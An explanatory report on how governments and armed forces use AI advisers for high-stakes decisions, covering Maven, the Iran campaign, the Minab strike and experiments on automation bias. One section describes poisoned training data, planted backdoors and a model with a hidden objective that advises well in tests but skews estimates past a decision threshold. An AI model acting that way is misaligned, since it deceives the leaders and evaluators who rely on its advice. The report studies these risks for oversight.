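# Delegating high-stakes political and military decisions to AI analysis: manipulation and hidden agendas

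## What it means to leave a decision to AI advice

An AI adviser is an artificial intelligence system whose summaries, forecasts, options or recommendations reach a decision-maker. Governments and armed forces have begun to use such systems in the staffs that prepare decisions for commanders and ministers. The work ranges from routine tasks, such as planning resupply, to questions that affect how a state responds to an international crisis, where a mistake can start a war.

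Governments say they will not let a machine make the final choice in the gravest decisions. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, record such assurances about nuclear weapons from the United States, Britain and France, and a similar agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024. It is harder to say how much of a decision stays with the person who formally makes it once software has sifted the evidence, estimated the risks and drawn up the options. That person may still judge the case, or may defer, which means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without independently judging its grounds. Deferring can be right, as it usually is when a minister orders an evacuation because of a flood forecast.

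### Language models and decision support systems

Many of the newer AI advisers run on a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and then answers questions and carries out tasks in words. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training process adjusts it after each error. In a later stage, post-training, developers refine it for particular uses. Erskine and Miller focus entirely on prediction, arguing that a model that produces a falsehood has not malfunctioned because truth was never the goal of its training. This is a fair account of the first stage but too sweeping for the finished product. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment, describes post-training as a growing source of improvement. It reports the most progress in mathematics, programming,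 the natural sciences and autonomous operation, though performance is still uneven overall. A wrong assessment can be as fluent as a right one, which makes errors hard to spot for someone reading a briefing.

A decision support system is software that processes information and proposes assessments or actions but leaves formal approval to a person. Armies used such systems, including weather models and simulations of whole campaigns, long before language models existed. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts what vendors and governments now want from these systems into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, which includes early warning that another state is preparing for war.

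### From raw reports to a signature

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical air strike planned with such a system. Analysts ask it to find targets. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by civilians nearby, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the analyst learns that the target is about to move, they ask for new options using only the forces already in place, and the revised plan involves a bigger blast. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians. They make the decision, but the software drew up the options and supplied the estimates they use to choose between them.

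Larger decisions can take the same path. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 30% chance that a neighbouring state is preparing an attack, and will mobilise the army if that chance reaches 50%. (This threshold treats a needless mobilisation and an attack on an unready country as equally bad mistakes.) Overnight, about four thousand items arrive: intercepts, pictures of rail yards, embassy cables and newspaper articles. The AI adviser reduces them to two pages, and the leader never sees most of the material. The adviser then puts the chance of attack at 55% and ranks the courses of action (the alternative plans that a staff puts before a commander or leader), which are a private warning, a partial call-up and full mobilisation. The leader signs the order for full mobilisation.

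The wording of an assessment affects how a leader uses it. Probasco and colleagues contrast a "90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases where certain indicators appeared. A leader with a threshold in mind can easily read the first as an instruction. The second prompts the leader to ask how many cases there were and how closely they resemble this one.

### Degrees of delegation

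Engineers have graded this kind of delegation since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale for undersea remote operation. The version in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The mobilisation case needs only five levels.

| What the AI does | What remains for the leader |
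| --- | --- |
| Summarises the reports | Estimating the danger, thinking of plans, choosing |
| Proposes options | Choosing among plans from the machine |
| Recommends one option | Approving or refusing it |
| Acts unless someone objects | Stopping the call-up before a deadline |
| Acts alone | Learning of it afterwards, perhaps only on asking |

A decision support system, by definition, stays in the first three rows. This can make its role look smaller than it is, because the old scale mostly grades the last steps of a decision. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a later refinement that separates acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An AI adviser may do nearly all of the first two and none of the last. The same work objects to placing automation and human control at opposite ends of a single scale, since a good design could have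 plenty of both. Whether a system advising a head of government can combine them depends partly on whether anyone has the time and skill to check the analysis behind its summary.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a more recent scale, which grades systems by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For the approver role, it lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open design problem. Requiring a person to sign a decision does not determine how much that person contributes to it.

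### Formal and real authority

Economists had met the same problem in firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior and a subordinate both look into a set of possible projects. With probability *E* the superior learns what each is worth, and then she picks her own favourite. With probability *e* the subordinate learns it. If he is informed and she is not, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

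*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

where *B* is the value to her of her best project and α, a number up to 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. At no point does she lose the right to overrule him.

Control over decisions can shift a long way even if the same leader signs every order. Suppose a leader works out the answer to 60% of questions, and the staff work out half of the rest. The staff's judgement then settles 20% of all cases. Now suppose the leader's share drops to 20%, and an AI adviser replaces the staff and answers 95% of the rest. The adviser's judgement then settles 76% of all cases.

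The leader's own figure would drop for a sensible reason, since checking is worth less the better the adviser is. In the model, a little more inquiry by the superior is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her. If α is 0.9, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that value from 0.55*B* to about 0.15*B*. Overload and urgency also reduce checking. With little time to act, Aghion and Tirole's superior makes a cursory check, or none if she trusts the subordinate enough. They also consider letting the subordinate go ahead while the superior keeps a costly power to stop him (the fourth row of the table). She then intervenes only when the loss from his choice is large.

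*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reproduces a public statement by Admiral Brad Cooper. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper wrote, adding that AI tools can turn hours or days of work into seconds. The first claim concerns formal authority. The speed described in the second gives people more time to check the AI's advice if the deadline stays the same, but less if the whole operation speeds up.

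Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI advisers imperfectly. The subordinate in the model wants something for himself, such as a better career or an easier project, whereas software can give poor advice without wanting anything. A more serious problem is that the superior in the model knows α, the degree to which the subordinate's aims match her own. A leader who believes α is 0.9 when it is far lower will check the advice as little as the model prescribes for 0.9 and get much worse results. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify at once, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A satellite photograph is close to hard information, while an estimate such as "55%" is soft unless the adviser shows how it was calculated.

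### Starting a war and choosing a target

Most public argument about military AI concerns weapons and targets, rather than the decision to begin or widen a war. Erskine and Miller point out that the United Nations Charter governs that decision, while international humanitarian law governs the choice of targets within a war. They also describe two ways AI could enter the decision to use force. Automated defences might respond to an attack, or to something that resembles one, without waiting for human approval. Or a decision support system might inform leaders who still make the final decision, which is the case that matters for advice.

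Advice on going to war is unusually hard to learn from. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, compare it with cryptography, where users know what they want and failures eventually become apparent because the enemy reads the messages and acts on them. After a decision to go to war, nobody can rerun history to see whether the neighbour would have attacked if the army had stayed in barracks. Probasco and colleagues note that forecasters have vast records of the weather but at most hundreds of cases of events such as uprisings. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI has flourished on plentiful data and repeated trials, both of which are scarce in war generally. A targeting system can build up a record of hits and misses, but an adviser on war and peace may have no record when a leader first needs to know how far to trust it.

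### Why leaders want such advice, and why others resist it

Rulers have wanted advice of this kind since ancient times. Probasco and colleagues recall that Croesus, king of Lydia, asked the oracles whether to march on Persia and heard that he would destroy a great empire. He marched, and the empire he destroyed was his own. A modern commander must keep track of friendly and enemy forces, supplies, weather and politics while all of them change, and software can quickly read everything that comes in. Human judgment about war also has room to improve. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) opposes such reliance on AI but grants that states have habitually overrated their chances of victory, that Russian and Western experts alike expected Ukraine to fall quickly in 2022, and that a machine has no grievances and feels no pressure to agree with the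 people around it.

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) tested these hopes with a group of technology and regional experts. The group considered an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences. The assistant did not speed up their deliberations. The experts wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people at the table. The discussion suggested that an assistant could reduce groupthink by challenging the favoured plan and raising neglected ones, but that a group that thought it all-knowing might converge on its view. One participant likened it to having Henry Kissinger in the room. Another worry was that the department with the most money would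 build the best adviser and gain influence through the assumptions built into it. The workshop shows how informed people reason about an imagined system in calm conditions, but not what they would do in a real crisis with a system that had been right for two years.

Beyond concerns about accuracy, Renic objects that success in war has no common scale. For Ukraine, it might mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Will, morale and luck are also hard to measure. A system that returns a percentage draws attention to what it can count and away from what the war is for. Renic cites American reliance on body counts and other statistics in Vietnam. People compiled those statistics without AI, so the example is evidence against a style of reasoning more than against a technology. AI would, however, make that reasoning easier to produce and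 more persuasive.

Individual users can show automation bias, accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led them to reject it. They can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting output they should have accepted.

### Four faults behind one number

The leader in the earlier example began at 30% and then read that the chance of attack was 55%. If the right figure, given that night's evidence, was 35%, at least four different faults could have produced the 20-point error, and the leader would have read the same page in each case.

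An AI's advice may be wrong simply by mistake, as when the system takes a harvest shipment for an armoured brigade. Another time it might make the opposite mistake, and a second analyst with the photographs could catch either one.

The advice may be slanted, meaning that it leans consistently in one direction without serving any goal of the model's own. A model that tends to read ambiguous troop movements as hostile will do so whichever neighbour is moving troops and whichever leader is asking. Sycophancy, telling users what they appear to want to hear, is similar, but its direction depends on the user, so a hawkish leader gets an estimate of 55% and a cautious one gets 20%. Testing the model on enough cases with known answers should reveal a consistent slant, and staff can then allow for it.

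Outside manipulation requires an enemy, or a third country that wants two others to fight. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, an adversary can corrupt a model's training data, feed the model false sensor readings during a crisis, or plant a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present).

The remaining possibility is a hidden objective, a goal that shapes a model's advice and that the model does not disclose. It can arise by accident in training, as a form of misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers or users did not intend. Someone can also plant one to serve a particular person, company or state, which is called a secret loyalty, so hidden objectives overlap with outside manipulation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that experiments with advanced models have produced the technical failures they list, including planted behaviours and misalignment,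 and they treat the military consequences as plausible rather than established. A hidden objective would be the hardest of these faults to allow for, because a model that pursued one competently could give sound advice in every test and in a hundred minor decisions, and add its twenty points only when they would carry the estimate past 50%.

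## How governments and armed forces use AI advice now

Most public evidence about military AI advisers comes from the United States, and most of that concerns the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the platform to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The first official statement linking the technology to particular strikes came in February 2024. According to Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (the headquarters for the Middle East) said Maven had helped identify targets for an attack on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria.

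### The Maven Smart System

Maven users work from a map. In 2024, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, including satellites, drones and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in live video with yellow boxes. When the user picks a target, Maven ranks the weapons that could reach it, based on time, distance and fuel. The user then chooses a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of them.

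Language models came later, and in November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to classified networks. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Interpreting intent matters more for decisions about war than spotting vehicles does, because a leader in a crisis mostly wants to know what the other side is about to do. However, CSIS takes much of its account from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, which show what the seller says the product can do. One demonstration, from 2023, included features that Palantir was still planning.

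On the scale of delegation, Maven proposes options and often recommends one, and a person approves it. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported over 100,000 by September 2026. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent item in its budget, and wrote that "AI-enabled decisionmaking" should be the cornerstone of its plan for linking commanders and forces. Maven's users include the regional commands, NATO allies and the Joint Staff, which serves the president's principal military adviser. Its analysis could therefore reach the president, though no public document shows how much of it does.

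### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. The Decoder, summarising reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that the system suggested targets with coordinates, ranked them by importance, recommended weapons based on stocks and past results, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. When damage reports came in, the system could produce a new target list within minutes (Klare, 2026).

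Some of these accounts use the figure of 1,000 for the targets that American forces struck, and others use it for the targets that the software suggested. The two numbers could differ widely, because armed forces keep files on fixed sites that analysts chose years earlier. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Maven may have found many of the first day's targets, or it may mainly have sorted an existing list.

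Estimates of the gain in speed also differ. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which implies somewhat under 500 a day. The estimates may measure different things, but neither source explains its calculation.

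Officials say that people reviewed the targets, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, has said that people always will. The Pentagon has not published how many reviewers there were, how long they took or how many of Maven's recommendations they rejected. The number of rejections would be especially useful, although a low number could mean either that the officers deferred to Maven or that its recommendations were good.

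CSIS quotes an assessment that, in an earlier exercise, a US Army corps using Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If 20 people working around the clock had to review 1,000 targets in a day, with one reviewer per target, each target would get about 29 minutes. Central Command may well have used far more people, and analysts had presumably examined many of the fixed sites before the war. Still, much of the software's appeal is that it needs fewer staff, and the staff it replaces might have noticed mistakes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

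### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

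The school building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed a painted sports field and new public entrances. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, attributes the failure to a note that nobody saw and to computer systems that did not share data. The Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the school as a military target when it passed the file to Central Command. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) adds that officials kept revalidating the target after the analyst's warning.

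Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's sources also blamed people, and former military leaders told the outlet that the compound would have been chosen as a target in advance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role.

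Bloomberg gave a different account in September, citing people involved in the military's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg as reporting that Maven took in the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a further Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's inquiry blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI, and that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, decided to hold the findings back until after the November elections. The later account comes from people closer to the inquiry, but they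 are anonymous, and the Pentagon had published nothing by late October.

Both accounts could be largely right. People left a wrong entry in a database, the software passed it on as a recommendation, and other people approved it. A commentary on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog argues that human error is hard to separate from the AI system because the system shapes how people process intelligence and make decisions.

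Bad records can also cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff had mislocated a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still had the embassy at its old address. Maven may have made matters worse at Minab by making an old entry look like a new finding and leaving less time to question it. Whether the reviewers showed automation bias depends on what they could see, and it appears that they had access to the satellite images but not the 2019 note. Nothing published suggests that the model was slanted or that anyone had tampered with it, so this looks like an ordinary mistake, the simplest kind of fault in an AI adviser.

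Central Command and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It cannot correct the master databases. These changes could well prevent another strike like the one in Minab. But AI now helps check the evidence as well as recommend the target, so reviewers could end up trusting it for both.

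### The Venezuela raid and the break with Anthropic

On 3 January 2026, eight weeks before the war with Iran, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Planners used Claude, reportedly through a Palantir system that has not been publicly named. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that Anthropic learned of this only afterwards. A company official said its chief worry was that it had not validated the model for compiling target lists. Anthropic knew the model's weaknesses best but could not see how the military was using it. Claude may have summarised reports, compared routes or done something else, so it is unclear how much the planners delegated to it.

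In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Military planners went on using it for a time, including in the Middle East. Anthropic sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington had ruled on the case by October. A bipartisan group of former officials warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

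Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions covered advice to commanders, which was Claude's main use in Maven. But the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon led Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and a party to the dispute, to say in March that "a rogue developer" could "poison the model" so that it disobeyed or tricked its users. He did not allege that anyone had done so.

Michael also complained that the Pentagon had depended on a single supplier. On 1 May it raised from one to eight the number of companies with advanced models cleared for its most highly classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September, and that Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better"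 and found xAI's Grok much faster.

Neither remark addresses whether the advice was right. Officers who had learned over a year where Claude tended to go wrong now had to learn the same about a different model in the same interface. Having several suppliers lets staff compare answers, but the Pentagon also has more models to test, and Kane and Chaudhry say it has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

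### GenAI.mil and ordinary staff work

The Pentagon uses Maven for operations, and in December 2025 it opened a separate service, GenAI.mil, for routine work on unclassified networks. GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini and had added Grok and ChatGPT by the end of August 2026. Vincent spoke to officials who use it. One had ordered staff to put every piece of work through AI before bringing it to the official's office. Another said they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect the service to an inbox. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, also reports that some early results in the armed services have fallen short of the hype.

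This is the lowest level of delegation, mostly summarising and drafting, but it can still affect what officials read. Under the official's order, a model processes every paper before it enters that office. If the paper is an assessment of another country's forces, the model may have determined which doubts stayed in.

In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who led the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he had become close to a chatbot he called "Chat" and was exploring how AI tools could improve his decisions as a commander. He talked about readiness and leadership, and gave no sign that a chatbot had influenced any decision about using force against North Korea.

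### Israel, Ukraine and China

In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider notes media reports that Israel used two AI tools, Gospel and Lavender, to draw up target lists in Gaza. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, with an error rate of about 10%. They also said that early in the war an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

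If the officers are right, Lavender formally recommended targets and people approved them, as with Maven. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can confirm a person's sex but can hardly find out whether that person is a fighter. The officers said reviewers could refuse a recommendation but seldom had grounds to. This is the clearest account of deference to AI in any current war, though it rests on unnamed witnesses and concerns targets in a war that had already begun.

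Ukraine's armed forces combine drone video, satellite images and reports from the front on a shared digital map called Delta. In 2024 the defence ministry said that its image-recognition software was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Helping soldiers see what is in front of them is a modest form of delegation, and the tools have limits. One Ukrainian told Air Force Times that automatic targeting caught fewer than half of targets because the rest were camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures are for image recognition that predates the current generation of models, so they are weak evidence of how well Maven performed in Iran.

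Evidence about China consists mostly of research papers and purchasing notices. In 2024 the South China Morning Post described a paper by researchers at China's National Defence University who had built an "AI commander" to act as the senior officer in computer war games, though it was confined to the laboratory. The same year Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, Meta's freely downloadable language model, to answer military questions and hoped it would one day support command decisions. In 2025 a team at Xi'an Technological University said its system, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

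These projects show what Chinese researchers want to build, but not that any Chinese headquarters takes advice from such a system. University teams also have reason to make their prototypes sound impressive. Schneider argues that rulers who distrust their generals may be drawn to AI as a loyal substitute, and that a system designed to support the regime would probably exaggerate the merits of what the ruler already wanted to do. The worry is plausible for any authoritarian government, but Schneider gives no example of this happening.

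### Prime ministers and cabinets

Political leaders have been more open than armed forces about using AI, perhaps because they have mostly used it on less sensitive questions. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the opposite course might be better. By his account, he still made the decisions himself. After criticism, his spokesman said that he did not give the chatbots sensitive information. Kristersson did not publish the conversations. In Britain, New Scientist used freedom of information law in 2025 to obtain some of the technology secretary's exchanges with ChatGPT. Peter Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

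Albania went further in name in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the "minister" for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts. If it did, Diella would be at the high end of the scale of delegation, where the machine acts alone or acts unless somebody objects. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so formal authority stayed with a person. Procurement also differs from foreign policy because a losing bidder can complain and a court can examine the award.

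The United Arab Emirates has come closest to having an AI adviser at the top of government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become a non-voting advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, analysing decisions as ministers made them and offering technical advice. The announcement did not specify which subjects the system would cover, whose model it would use or whether its advice would be public.

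### Advice on whether to go to war

There is no public evidence that a leader has deferred to an AI adviser on whether to use force. American planners used Claude in both the raid on Venezuela and the attack on Iran that Trump ordered, but the reporting describes only how AI helped to carry out his decisions. It does not show a model estimating whether Iran would back down or recommending that the president attack.

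That lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there have been none. Investigators of Minab had a ruined school, photographs and the names of the dead, and senators pressed the Pentagon for answers. Even so, in a letter released in July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) complained that Congress had not received the findings, and what the public knows about AI's role comes mainly from leaks. Bad advice before a war would leave far less evidence. The records would be on classified networks that the model's developer may be unable to see, and governments often keep papers about such decisions secret for decades.

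The United States may also be becoming less open about military AI. In November 2026, after Trump had ordered a new name for the Pentagon's main AI office, experts were urging the office to share more with the public, as its predecessor had done (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

Even full access to the files might not show whether a leader deferred to AI advice. A historian would also need to know why the leader accepted the advice and whether anyone had examined the reasons behind it. The leader may not even know that AI was involved. For example, an analyst might ask a model to tighten a paper on a neighbour's troop movements, and the model might drop a sentence saying that the movements match a yearly exercise. After three more officials shorten the paper, the prime minister sees a warning under the analyst's name.

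## Why people accept or reject a machine's recommendation

An observer can tell whether someone deferred to a machine only by knowing what that person thought before seeing its advice. Government files seldom record this, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people answer a question, see a recommendation and then answer again.

### How researchers measure reliance

If a question has two possible answers, researchers count how often people switch after advice. If the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

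weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 30%, hears 70% from an AI adviser and moves to 60%. The leader has moved 30 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight given to the advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A leader who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, and one who adopts it outright gives it 1. If the adviser agrees with the leader, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero, even though the leader may become much more confident.

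Neither measure shows whether the person was right to move. The leader's error shrank from 35 points to 5 if the best estimate on that night's evidence was 65%, but grew from 5 points to 25 if it was 35%. The weight is 0.75 in both cases, and it would be the same if the leader had spent an hour with the satellite pictures and found the adviser's case convincing, which is not deference. To call a response automation bias or algorithm aversion, researchers need a task with a known answer, and that rules out most of the questions leaders face in a crisis.

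### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task with a known answer. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten more, in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and gave an answer. In most of these rounds, they then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

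Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that people with some knowledge of AI were more likely to switch their answers after AI advice than people with the least or the most. The predicted chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, rose to 25% further up and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Switching also depended on people's confidence in their own ability. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

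These rates include both switches that corrected a mistake and switches that introduced one. The experiment also made the advice right in only about half the rounds, no better than chance on a question with two answers. Respondents would have done best to ignore it, but they had no way to know that. No army would knowingly use such an adviser, so the study is better evidence about who trusts an unfamiliar machine than about how people treat one that is nearly always right. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. The fieldwork dates from 2022, when few people had used a language model.

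Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25, focusing on the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's answer 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also leaned towards disagreeing, by 7 percentage points, that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the comparison group leaned towards agreeing by 27.

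The gap between the public and the cadets might have little to do with AI. In practice rounds with no time limit, the public got 52% right, about what guessing would produce, and the cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking any advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, and the cadets, as future officers, may have tried harder.

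Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than bias. This figure is probably too high. They say they looked at rounds where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total of 516 is close to the 524 expected if they included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them). If they did include all those rounds, a cadet who was right from the start, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected advice.

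The two studies differ on what protects people from bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn point to knowledge of AI. In the West Point analysis, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, but being a cadet did. These findings could both hold, because the West Point analysis tested for a straight-line effect and Horowitz and Kahn had found a curve. It is unclear whether the cadets' result came from the academy's AI courses, its general training, or the kind of person who applies.

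Cadets also responded more to whether the adviser was described as tested than to whether it was human. The "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were responding only to a statement on a screen, even if their response seems sensible. A supplier could put the same statement in a brochure.

### Professionals in simulated crises

"Bolts from the blue", an article by Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University, used two large simulations with military and policy professionals to compare crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid and with AI that had authority to decide on its own. According to a summary by the university's Wilder School, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge in several respects. When it was a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis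 without it. Whyte concludes that exposure to a new technology will not remove the problem, because people are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible.

The VCU Wilder School also describes an experiment by Whyte in which nearly 700 people working in homeland security or emergency management in the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia played through a case of interference by a foreign government. In *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem*, Whyte (2025) uses simulation data to argue that professionals decide differently when they think of AI as a single thing with uniform powers. An official with that belief might trust a model's guess about a foreign leader's intentions because the same model is good at reading satellite images.

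The professionals in Whyte's study grew more cautious around AI, which seems to conflict with the fear that people will defer to it. But they grew cautious when the machine had authority to act, whereas in the aircraft experiments it could only advise. A leader with an AI adviser is in the second situation, where Whyte found roughly normal behaviour. This may be reassuring, or it may mean that people see little reason to be wary of a system that only advises. Hesitation also doesn't always lead to rejection, since someone who asks for more intelligence may get it from the same system and then accept the original recommendation.

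### From cadets to presidents

A president deciding whether to go to war may have days, a room full of advisers and thousands of lives at stake, while a cadet in the experiment has ten seconds, a picture and nothing to lose. Some of these differences should make the president less likely to defer to a machine. The experts in the workshop run by Chivvis and Kavanagh, for example, did not simply trust their imaginary assistant's advice.

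Other differences point the opposite way. The cadet could check the advice by looking at the aircraft's tail, but nobody can directly observe a foreign leader's intentions. The cadet also had no history with the adviser, while a president's staff might have seen theirs perform well for two years. It is hard to say which differences would matter more. Horowitz and Kahn justify surveying the public partly by noting that fairly junior personnel, not people in the White House, identify aircraft.

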